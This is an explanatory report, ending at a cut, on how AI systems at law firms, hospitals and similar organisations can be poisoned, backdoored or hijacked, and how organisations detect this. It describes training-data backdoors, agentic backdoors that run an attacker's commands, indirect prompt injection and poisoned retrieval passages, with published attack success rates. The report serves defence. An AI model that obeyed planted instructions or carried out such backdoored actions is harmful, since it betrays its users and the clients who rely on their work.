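# Data poisoning, tampering and hacking in AI systems used for professional work, and how organisations monitor for them

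## What is an AI system at work made of, and where can it be attacked?

Data poisoning, tampering and hacking are ways of corrupting an artificial intelligence (AI) system or stealing the information it holds. Data poisoning means adding or altering data that the system learns from or consults in order to change its behaviour. Tampering also covers changes to the software and settings around that data, and hacking means getting into a computer system without permission. These attacks matter to law firms, hospitals, banks, consultancies and software teams because they use AI for work that clients, patients and courts depend on.

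Most such systems are built around a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text from patterns it has learned in a very large body of writing. A model alone cannot tell a lawyer what the firm advised a client last year. To do that, it needs documents, instructions and links to other software. The whole chain that produces an answer is called the pipeline. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the AI service, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its work. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks for the US standards institute NIST, that different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build applications on it. The deployer has usually never seen the training data, and the provider cannot know who wrote the documents in the deployer's files.

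Every part of the chain gives an attacker another place to start, and together these places are called the attack surface. Agents are AI systems that take actions as well as produce text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, says that an agent's model, tools, outside data, memory and planning software each widen the attack surface.

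### One question at an invented law firm

Calder & Rowe is an invented law firm with invented clients and software. Its AI research assistant uses the firm's past files and outside legal sources to answer questions. The firm's technology team assembled the assistant. The team rents a model that runs on the provider's computers, keeps the documents in the firm's own cloud storage and pays a legal publisher for access to a database of judgments.

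An associate at the firm acts for a hospital group whose software supplier has lost patient records. The contract caps the supplier's liability, and the associate wants to know whether the hospitals can recover more. The associate types the question and attaches the contract. Together they make up the user's prompt, so the supplier's lawyers, who drafted most of the contract, wrote part of the prompt.

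The software then puts the system prompt in front of the question. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, usually unseen by users, for how a model should behave in a given product. At Calder & Rowe, the instructions are to cite a source for every proposition and to prefer recent judgments. The prompt is ordinary text in a file or a database, as it was in Lilli, the internal assistant at the consultancy McKinsey. Anyone who can edit that text can change the answers for everyone in the firm at once.

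The system then searches the index, a store of document passages. Finding the relevant passages is called retrieval, and a system that writes its answer from them uses retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Long before the associate asked the question, software had cut the firm's memos, letters and judgments into passages and converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system converts the question in the same way and retrieves the passages with the closest numbers. In this case they are a retired partner's memo on liability caps, two summaries of judgments and a letter from the other side in an old dispute.

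Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide this path into six stages: the raw sources, indexing, retrieval, assembling the chosen passages, writing the answer and delivering it. Their main point is that an attacker "need not touch the model or the user-visible prompt", because changing what the search finds can be enough.

The assistant also has agent memory, a store of notes that lasts from one session to the next. *MemLineage* (2026), a paper on protecting such stores, describes two ways to add a note. The surrounding software can write it at a user's request, or the agent can record an observation of its own. A later search selects some notes and adds them to the next prompt. Here it retrieves a harmless note that this associate likes short answers with paragraph numbers, but a false note about the law would reach the prompt in the same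 way.

The model receives everything gathered so far as a single text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of LLM applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. The model may therefore treat a sentence in the old letter as a command. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, in which the AI follows instructions hidden in content it reads, as if its user had given them.

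The model itself is a vast set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does well on example data. Training starts with pre-training on enormous quantities of general text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised collection, which might be example answers commissioned by the provider or, if a firm chooses, the firm's own past memos. Someone who slips material into either collection may be able to leave a backdoor, a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears.

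The model first outputs a request for the full text of one of the judgments. This request is a tool call, and the software that carries it to the publisher's database is a connector. Other connectors link the assistant to the firm's email and filing systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that a tool call "crosses a trust boundary" because generated text now triggers an action in another system. In its example, a file reader and an email sender are each harmless alone, but together they can send documents outside the organisation. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a tool can also send instructions back to the model along with the data.

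Once the judgment arrives, the model writes four paragraphs with citations and concludes that the cap probably holds. A log records the question, the passages, the tool calls and the answer. An investigator would need that log if anything later looked wrong, but it also holds a second copy of everything confidential in the exchange.

### Who can reach which part

Control of Calder & Rowe's assistant is spread over the firm, its suppliers and, less obviously, people who write to the firm.

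| Part | Who controls it | Who else could alter it | Who else could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | The associate | The author of any attachment; anyone who takes over the associate's account | The firm's administrators; the provider |
| System prompt | The firm's technology team | Anyone with write access to the file or database that holds it | The provider; a user who gets the model to repeat it |
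| Index | The firm's technology team | Anyone whose documents the firm files, opponents included | The cloud company; staff whose searches cross client boundaries |
| Agent memory | The firm's technology team | Users; authors of text that the agent turns into a note | Other users, if they share one memory |
| Model | The provider | Authors of web pages in the training data; intruders at the provider | Anyone who steals the weights |
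| Connectors and tools | The publisher and other suppliers | Suppliers' staff; intruders at a supplier | The supplier, which receives each request |
| Answer | The firm's software | Anyone who can change that software | The provider; the client and the court, once the associate uses it |
| Log | The firm; the provider, for any log of its own | Administrators; an agent with write access | Anyone who breaks into either log |

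The index is the hardest of these to call safe or unsafe. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a paper on keeping agents within set limits, separates retrieval tools that the operator fully controls from those whose data outsiders can influence. The firm's document store has features of both, because the firm controls the store but outsiders wrote much of what is in it, including opponents' letters, experts' reports and clients' emails.

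Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they can control. An attacker who controls training data might publish web pages that the provider later collects. One who controls the model might offer a doctored version for others to download. Control of a resource means being able to change a document that the system will consult, and query access means only being able to type in questions. For a stranger to Calder & Rowe, the document is probably the easiest way in, because a firm in litigation has to accept the other side's letters and will normally file them.

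*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists the parts of a system whose compromise undermines the security of the whole: the weights and system prompt, the software that runs and confines tools, the store of passwords and digital keys, and the index and the processes that fill it. A deployer cannot repair a model it rents, but it does control what reaches the model and what the model's output can trigger. The survey advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

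Permissions need the same suspicion, because they can change during a task. An agent that checks a permission at the first step and acts on it at the fifth is using what *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls stale authority. Agent software rarely checks again. If Calder & Rowe bars the associate from a client's files at noon because of a conflict of interest, an agent that checked at nine might keep opening them all afternoon.

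### Wrong answers, leaks and outages

Security specialists sort attacks by the property the attacker wants to break. An attack on integrity makes the system produce something that serves the attacker, such as an answer that overstates the strength of the supplier's cap. An attack on confidentiality obtains restricted information, which at Calder & Rowe could be the hospitals' settlement figure or the system prompt. An attack on availability stops people from using the system when they need it, for example by flooding the assistant with work the night before a hearing. Vassilev and colleagues add a further aim, misuse, in which someone gets round the owner's restrictions to obtain harmful output. A single attack can have several of these aims. One planted letter might both slant an answer and cause the agent to email a file to a stranger.

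Poisoning is mainly a threat to integrity. Vassilev and colleagues use the word only for interference with training, while Xu and colleagues also apply it to false material in a store that the system consults. The wider sense is more useful for most firms, since their staff add documents every day and may never train a model. RAG is attractive because the system can draw on new documents without retraining, but that includes any documents an attacker adds.

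Many wrong answers involve no attacker. LLMs make things up, which is known as hallucination. The Australian Signals Directorate attributes this to training that typically rewards output resembling text that people rated highly, rather than recognising when a question is beyond what the model knows. A system given the right documents may still draw on the model's internal knowledge without clearly marking where it did so. People also make mistakes with data, and *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, lists unintentional errors and duplicate records among the risks.

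Drift is an unintended change over time in a system's inputs or performance. The NSA guidance describes the resulting decline as natural and expected. Its examples include a data source that switches from miles to kilometres without anyone adjusting the model, and a merger after which staff open files in new patterns that a security system may mistake for an attack. At Calder & Rowe, drift might begin when the firm takes on a team of employment lawyers and the assistant starts getting questions that its index covers badly.

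An associate may be unable to tell these causes apart, because each could produce the same answer on the screen. Suppose the assistant's answer is wrong and the cap does not hold. An opponent may have planted a misleading memo in the files, the model may have garbled a sound one, or a clerk may have filed a rejected draft as the final version. Or the courts may have changed the law last month, so that a memo that was correct when the partner wrote it is now outdated. Only the planted memo is an attack, and it calls for an investigation and a search for others like it, whereas an outdated memo needs replacing. Telling drift from attack usually requires a record of how the system has behaved over time.

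### Why professional work is exposed

Much of this applies to any organisation with a chatbot, but professional firms differ first in what they put into the system. Calder & Rowe's index holds things clients told their lawyers in confidence, in one place and easy to search. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agentic systems are attractive targets because they accumulate prompts, stored documents and the keys to connected services. Information can also leak within the firm. If another team once advised the supplier, a search that ignores the barrier between the two teams could show the associate the supplier's private advice.

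The same assistant also works on hundreds of cases. A junior lawyer who misunderstands liability caps gets one memo wrong at a time, and colleagues may notice the mistake. A false passage in the index remains there, and Xu and colleagues describe how such material can keep affecting answers across separate questions and sessions. Anyone at the firm who asks about caps may be given the false passage, including people who have never heard of the case it came from.

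People further along also rely on the work without seeing how the firm produced it. The hospital group may settle for less because of the associate's advice. A judge may read an argument that began as the assistant's four paragraphs. Vassilev and colleagues point out that integrity attacks exploit the trust that businesses place in these systems. In a law firm, the client's trust in the lawyer adds to the lawyer's trust in the software.

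The legal profession still holds a human responsible for the work. According to the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Best Practices* (2026), AI creates no new ethical duties, and lawyers answer fully for their work whether or not they used it. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaced a 2023 version and now also covers agents, at the request of the state's Supreme Court. The associate therefore has to check the assistant's answer. Checking works well against an invented citation, because the associate will find no such case. A poisoned memo is harder to catch because it is a real document that carries a partner's name and supports the answer word for word. To catch it, the associate would have to redo the legal research behind the memo, which would take the time the assistant was meant to save.

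## How little poisoned training data does it take to change a model?

A planted memo in Calder & Rowe's index does harm only when a search retrieves it, and the firm can end the problem by deleting it. Poisoned training data is harder to undo because it changes the model's weights, and deleting the data afterwards doesn't restore them. In the best-known experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models trained on billions of words. It is much less certain that so few could plant a dangerous one in a commercial model.

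### How training ties a trigger to a behaviour

During pre-training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training software compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that token more likely. Nothing in this process checks whether the text is true or even makes sense.

Suppose a few hundred training documents contain the same odd phrase, followed each time by nonsense. Training adjusts the model's weights to predict those documents better, which makes nonsense more likely after the phrase. This barely affects predictions on ordinary text, because ordinary text never contains the phrase. The model now has a backdoor triggered by the phrase, and a tester who never types it will see a normal model.

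An attacker can also plant a falsehood that needs no trigger, such as a claim that a safe vaccine causes some illness. The model could then repeat it to anyone who asks about the vaccine. Unlike a backdoor, the falsehood competes with accurate articles, which push the model's weights the other way, so it would probably need to make up a substantial share of the training text on the subject.

### The 250-document experiment

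Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models look safe because they train on more text, so the attacker would have to write more to reach the same percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research centre for AI).

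The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

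Each poisoned document contained an ordinary excerpt, then the trigger, then random tokens. If the attack succeeded, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Anthropic explains that gibberish is easy to measure straight after pre-training, whereas a behaviour such as writing insecure code can be measured reliably only after further training.

The measure was perplexity, which captures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

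perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The team had each model continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken. By the end of training, 250 poisoned documents had produced a rise of more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 were too few for the attack to work in any of them.

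The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens that the smallest model normally received, and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The attack still worked even though the poisoned share was nearly 22 times smaller. If the attack had needed the same share of the data in both models, the largest would have required about 5,400 poisoned documents. If it had needed 0.1% of the largest model's data, an attacker would have had to supply about 155,000.

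"Near-constant" is a fair description, though the curves were not identical. According to Anthropic, the smallest model showed a rise of about 240 after 250 documents, while the two largest reached 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the results for different model sizes were hard to tell apart. The two largest models began producing gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which suggests that the failed runs with 100 stopped just short of a threshold.

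Souly and colleagues then tried a different behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway point and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Each example was less effective when many were packed into the same training step. The team suspects the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn to respond to the trigger.

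The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs is not always 250. It varies with the behaviour and with how the examples arrive during training, but it hardly depends on the amount of clean data. In one experiment, the team fed Pythia batches made up entirely of poisoned text, about 1,000 passages each. The backdoor became strong after around four batches, whether Pythia had completed a quarter of its training or nearly all of it.

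### From gibberish to harmful actions

A model that produces gibberish only when someone types a trigger is a nuisance. A law firm or hospital has more to fear from an agent that runs an attacker's program or sends files to a stranger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that success with gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex data-stealing routine in a leading model. The largest model in the experiment was also small by today's standards.

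In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoning could produce a more dangerous behaviour, running an attacker's command when a trigger appears. They trained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned only this pre-training text, then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. They gave each agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command, because a working agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

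With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest agent produced the command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in the victim's own request. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was rare and the attacker had to place it where the agent would read it. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they scored about as well as unpoisoned agents on tests of general ability.

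But 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, or about half a million of the team's short documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the agent with the rare trigger produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in the 250 long documents that reliably caused gibberish in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A similar volume of text was therefore much less effective when the attacker wanted the model to take an action. A 1.4% rate is far from reliable control, but it could still be serious for an agent that thousands of people use all day.

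Larger models seem to be more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues trained three models on the same amount of text, and the ordinary trigger's success rate was 13.1% in the smallest, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found the same tendency in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. A model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion, and it did slightly better on normal tasks. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the resources to test this, and a trend across three small models is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

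### Getting documents past data selection

In the experiments so far, the poison was already in the training data. An attacker on the open web has to get it there first, which Anthropic regards as the main obstacle. An attacker who could guarantee that a provider would collect one poisoned page could make that page longer, so needing only a few documents helps an attacker less than it seems.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely an attacker is to get poisoned text into training data by automatically posting comments on other people's websites, as a propaganda network does. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers inserted the comments into saved copies of web pages and ran these through the software that developers use to prepare training data.

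Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments. Filters for layout, language and quality then let through only 5.5% of the pages that remained. Multiplying the three gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million and consider it feasible with automated tools.

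That estimate could be too high or too low. Most of the loss comes from pages with no comment section, which an attacker can skip. For pages with one, the same figures imply about 6,300 comments, if moderators remove none. But the comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens. At roughly four tokens to three words, 250 such comments hold about 3% as much poisoned text as the study's 250 documents, and nobody has shown that so little would work.

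Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. Gibberish is convenient for researchers because it is easy to measure, but it may be among the attacks least likely to survive a modern data pipeline, while false claims in fluent prose are more likely to survive.

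### False claims that need no trigger

Graf and colleagues also trained models on such claims. They planted text that favoured one brand over its rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how often a model rated the favoured brand's version of a sentence as more likely. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised that rate from 52.5% to 63.7%.

When the percentages are converted to token counts, the effect follows the amount of poisoned text fairly closely, although the earlier reasoning about competition suggests that its share should matter most here. About 260,000 poisoned tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points. About 280,000 moved a model with 709 million parameters by 11.1 points, even though it was trained on eleven times as much text. This is possibly because the web contains few direct comparisons of Citroën and Renault, so there was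 little to dilute the poison. A subject with a large and accurate literature might be harder to poison.

Dilution does seem to protect a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a larger share of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly follows

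Δ ≈ C × εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. Since the damage depends on the share, more clean text reduces it. A vandal who wants to make a whole model worse therefore faces a much bigger job than someone who wants to plant one hidden response.

Planted falsehoods could do the most direct harm in medicine. Alber and colleagues at New York University published an experiment on medical data poisoning in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, soon drew attention to it in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). The team worked with the Pile, a widely used public collection of training text that includes medical papers. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with false claims about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles, which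 a language model wrote for five US dollars, according to the paper as quoted in Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*.

Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that covers the study, specifies that these were responses to adversarial prompts, which are written to elicit bad answers. That is a real effect for such a small cost, but Tangermann's headline greatly overstates it by declaring the whole model compromised, since most answers did not get worse.

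The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. This is probably because the questions cover the whole of medicine, so errors on one subject barely change the total score. Many benchmarks also ask the model to choose among given answers, whereas the harm appeared in free text. Hu and colleagues' ability tests also missed the poisoning, because none of them contained the trigger. Benchmark scores therefore give a hospital very little evidence about whether a model it is buying has been poisoned.

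Alber and colleagues therefore built software that checks the medical claims in a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. The software flags any claim it cannot match. NYU Langone, the team's hospital, reports that it caught 91.9% of the malicious content, in nearly real time and on ordinary computers.

The method's weakness is false alarms, with around one flag in five wrong. The review reports a precision (the proportion of flags that were correct) of 81.3%, though its other scores imply about 80%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless answers that get flagged, could be higher or lower than one in five, depending on how much of the test material was harmful. The method also depends on having the right facts in the graph, so it might flag a correct answer about a new treatment. Calder & Rowe would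 struggle to build an equivalent, because whether a liability cap holds can rarely be expressed as a fixed relationship between two terms.

### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

Fewer people can add to a fine-tuning set than to the public web. Souly and colleagues tested poisoned fine-tuning data on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They trained it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests.

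They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and there they also planted the switch to German. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the attack passed 80% success at between 50 and 90 poisoned ones. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The team fitted a formula to these results,

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^b),

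where n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, an attacker facing 100,000 examples instead of 1,000 needs only about five more poisoned ones for the same result. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the weak dependence on size matters more than the exact curve.

Training settings can matter more than size. The learning rate controls how strongly each example changes the weights, and when the team lowered it to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. Other experiments have produced similar counts. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of about 91%, with a trigger that involved no telltale word. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* gives a range of 100 to 500 for medical AI. In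 its hypothetical example, an insider adds 250 altered images to a hospital's collection of a million, and the system begins to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients.

A backdoor can also affect tasks other than the one whose training data was poisoned. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which poison in a single dataset affected more than ten tasks that the dataset did not cover. So if a firm fine-tunes a model on poisoned examples of contract summaries, the backdoor might also affect letters drafted with the same model.

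### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Providers train a model in several stages after pre-training, and a firm may add another. If later training on clean data reliably removed backdoors, poisoned data on the open web would matter much less, but experiments testing this have had mixed results.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Further training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | Switch to German | More clean pre-training | The backdoor, which weakened slowly |
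| Souly and colleagues, Llama | Compliance with harmful requests | 100,000 clean examples | Almost nothing |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switch to German | At least 100 corrective examples | Success below 30% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Attacker's command, ordinary trigger | Three stages of clean training | Success on 92.7% of prompts |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters | Preference for a brand, no trigger | Clean chat and safety examples | A shift of 2.6 points, down from 19 |

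The corrective examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo were German questions with English answers, so they targeted exactly the behaviour the team had planted. A real defender would not know which behaviour to correct, which makes the result less reassuring than it looks.

Hu and colleagues' backdoor hardly showed after pre-training, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent works. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format, and the backdoor's success rate jumped to 92.7%. Two more stages of training barely changed that. The poisoned documents behind this result stated the false rule in ordinary prose. Documents that imitated conversations led to a success rate of only 3.2%. The team suggests that the prose gave the model something like a belief, which it could apply in new settings and which later training did not contradict.

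Safety training does not reliably remove backdoors either. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors for writing insecure code survived safety training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) argues that even harmless reinforcement learning can strengthen a dormant backdoor, citing earlier evidence that it amplifies patterns a model already has. A firm that fine-tunes a rented model on its own clean memos should not assume that doing so removes a backdoor.

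### What a firm can inspect

Deployers cannot check the text used to train a commercial model, because providers rarely release it and there is too much of it to read. The largest training run in Souly and colleagues' study used 260 billion tokens, which is small by commercial standards but would take one person about 1,500 years to read without a break. Hu and colleagues recommend that developers favour trusted sources and screen for poisoned data, but concede that a filter would have to catch almost all of it. Deployers can ask the provider how it selects data. They can also scan the finished model for backdoors, but the results are uncertain.

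A fine-tuning set is different because the firm assembles it. Suppose Calder & Rowe collects 5,000 past memos, including 90 bad ones that someone has planted. A partner who reads 100 at random has about an 84% chance of seeing at least one of the bad memos. If 250 of 260 million web pages were poisoned, the chance of finding one in a random sample of 100 would be about one in 10,000.

A reviewer who comes across a bad memo may not recognise it. *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a guide for clinicians, recommends looking for misinformation and other harmful content and removing any example that contains it. This takes a subject expert, and a backdoor example may contain no false statements. Automatic quality filters can remove most poisoned examples, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, but a few dozen remaining examples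 may be enough for an attack to work.

The firm's other advantage is that it can trace each memo's provenance, meaning who wrote it, who added it to the set and whether anyone edited it afterwards. This matters most when outsiders help build the set. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often gather fine-tuning examples from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but add that few people have studied how practical such an attack is.

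Many firms never fine-tune a model, so they have no fine-tuning data to check. They may face a greater risk from the index of documents their AI tools search. For tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes malicious instructions in the material they read as often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

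## How can false documents or memories corrupt answers without touching the model?

Even if a firm never trains its model, each search adds the text it finds to the model's prompt. A false document can therefore change an answer as soon as it is in the index, without changing the model's weights. In the experiment that began this line of research, planting five passages per question in a store of 2.7 million produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time. Later researchers often succeeded with a single passage, but their results depended heavily on how the system searched for and processed the text.

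### How a search ranks passages

An embedding is a vector, usually of hundreds of numbers. To compare a question's vector q with a passage's vector d, many systems calculate their cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖).

The top half multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom half divides by the vectors' lengths, so that only their directions matter. With two numbers in each vector, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while a passage at (5, 0) scores 15 / 25 = 0.60. The system gives the model the k passages with the highest scores. The developers choose k, and most of the experiments below used five or ten.

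The score reflects subject and wording but not truth. A false passage about liability caps can therefore score as high as a true one. Suppose the associate at Calder & Rowe asks whether the supplier's cap holds, k is five, and someone has added three passages which falsely state that courts always enforce such caps. With invented scores, the ranking might look like this:

| Passage | Similarity | Rank before | Rank after |
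|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passage A | 0.91 | – | 1 |
| Planted passage B | 0.89 | – | 2 |
| Planted passage C | 0.86 | – | 3 |
| Retired partner's memo on caps | 0.84 | 1 | 4 |
| Judgment that upheld a cap | 0.81 | 2 | 5 |
| Judgment that struck down a cap | 0.79 | 3 | 6 |
| Textbook extract | 0.75 | 4 | 7 |
| Letter from an old dispute | 0.72 | 5 | 8 |

The model now reads three false passages and two genuine ones. It never receives the judgment that struck down a cap, which the hospitals need most. Two more planted passages with scores above 0.84 would leave no genuine text.

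The firm may also hold a million letters about tax and employment, but these offer no protection because they score far too low to affect the top five results. As with poisoned training data, an attacker doesn't need to plant more documents just because the clean collection is large.

### Two conditions for a planted passage

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out what a planted passage has to achieve. The search must return it among the top k, which they call the retrieval condition. It must also lead the model to the attacker's answer, which they call the generation condition. The two can conflict. A passage that merely repeated the question would rank very high but would contain no answer. An attack succeeds only when the passage meets both, so roughly

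P(success) ≈ P(retrieved) × P(steers the answer, once retrieved).

The attacker in this study could not read the store or send questions to the model. In the stricter of two settings, the attacker also had no access to the search software, but knew which question a user would ask. The researchers used Natural Questions, a standard test set of factual questions, with a store of 2,681,468 passages. They planted five passages for each target question, and in the stricter setting the system gave the false answer to 97% of the questions.

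That figure is less alarming than it looks. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) points out that when the system retrieves five passages (k = 5), five planted ones can fill every place. The model then has no true passage to compare them with, so the test shows whether it accepts what it is given, not whether it can judge between conflicting sources. A firm's assistant would more often retrieve one false document among several sound ones.

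Xu and colleagues also list attacks in which planted text makes a system refuse legitimate questions rather than answer them falsely, which would be an attack on availability.

### What one document can do

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricted the attacker to one planted text per question. Korn then tried that attack on four kinds of RAG system, all using GPT-5-mini. The test used 921 questions from Natural Questions for which an ordinary search returned a correct passage among its top ten results. Korn also tested a plain false passage that was not written to rank highly or discredit other sources. It stands in for the outdated and mistaken documents that every organisation has.

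| System | How it reads | Success of the attack | Success of a plain false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | One search, ten passages in one prompt | 81.9% | 30.7% |
| Agentic RAG | The model chooses its searches and can repeat them | 43.8% | 9.4% |
| Debate | Ten copies of the model read one passage each, then discuss | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Recursive | The model writes code to sort and compare about 2,600 passages | 24.4% | 16.1% |

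These percentages cover only questions that each system answered correctly before the poisoning. Three of the systems each answered about 92% of the questions correctly. The debating system answered only 56.6% correctly, mostly because it often gave no definite answer, and Korn warns that this version may be weaker than the original design.

The gap between plain and recursive RAG is large, but Korn's experiment cannot show what causes it. The recursive system may compare sources better, or one false passage may have less influence among 2,600 passages than among ten.

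The plain false passage illustrates both conditions. An ordinary search returned it for about 61.5% of questions, and when it did, plain RAG gave the false answer 49.3% of the time. Together these rates imply a success rate of about 30%, close to the 30.7% that Korn measured. The search returned the attack document almost every time, which alone would have raised the success rate from about 31% to 49%. Its more persuasive text accounts for the rest of the rise to 82%. The 31% matters even to a firm that nobody is attacking, because a rejected draft in its files could do the same damage.

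Readers would rarely have been warned. Under attack, plain RAG gave the right answer and pointed out the conflict in 7.5% of responses, and the debating system did so in 21.6%. GPT-5-mini also classified the responses, in separate runs, and comparison with human labels suggests the true rates were about half as high.

Stronger models have not solved the problem. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five attacks, each using a single planted document of at most 100 words, on eight models, with 100 questions from each of three test sets. On GPT-5.5, the most successful attack produced the wrong answer for 69% to 91% of questions, depending on the test set, and the least successful for 29% to 44%. An attacker who doesn't know which model a firm uses could not be sure of picking the best attack. Newer models were not consistently safer. The best attack on GPT-5.2 succeeded on 91%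 to 99% of questions, compared with 41% to 67% on the older GPT-4o.

Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the wrong answer appeared in the response, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. Korn did not count such cases. The difference seems to have mattered little in the one combination both studies tested. The same attack on GPT-5-mini with Natural Questions had success rates of 83% and 81.9%.

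The way researchers count successful attacks can change how defences compare. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, separated answers that endorsed the false claim from answers that only mentioned it, and the ranking of defences changed. Some defences also introduced the false answer where the undefended system had not given it. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes that a refusal usually counts as a failed attack, so a defence can look excellent by refusing most questions, even though users don't get the answers they need.

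### Rerankers

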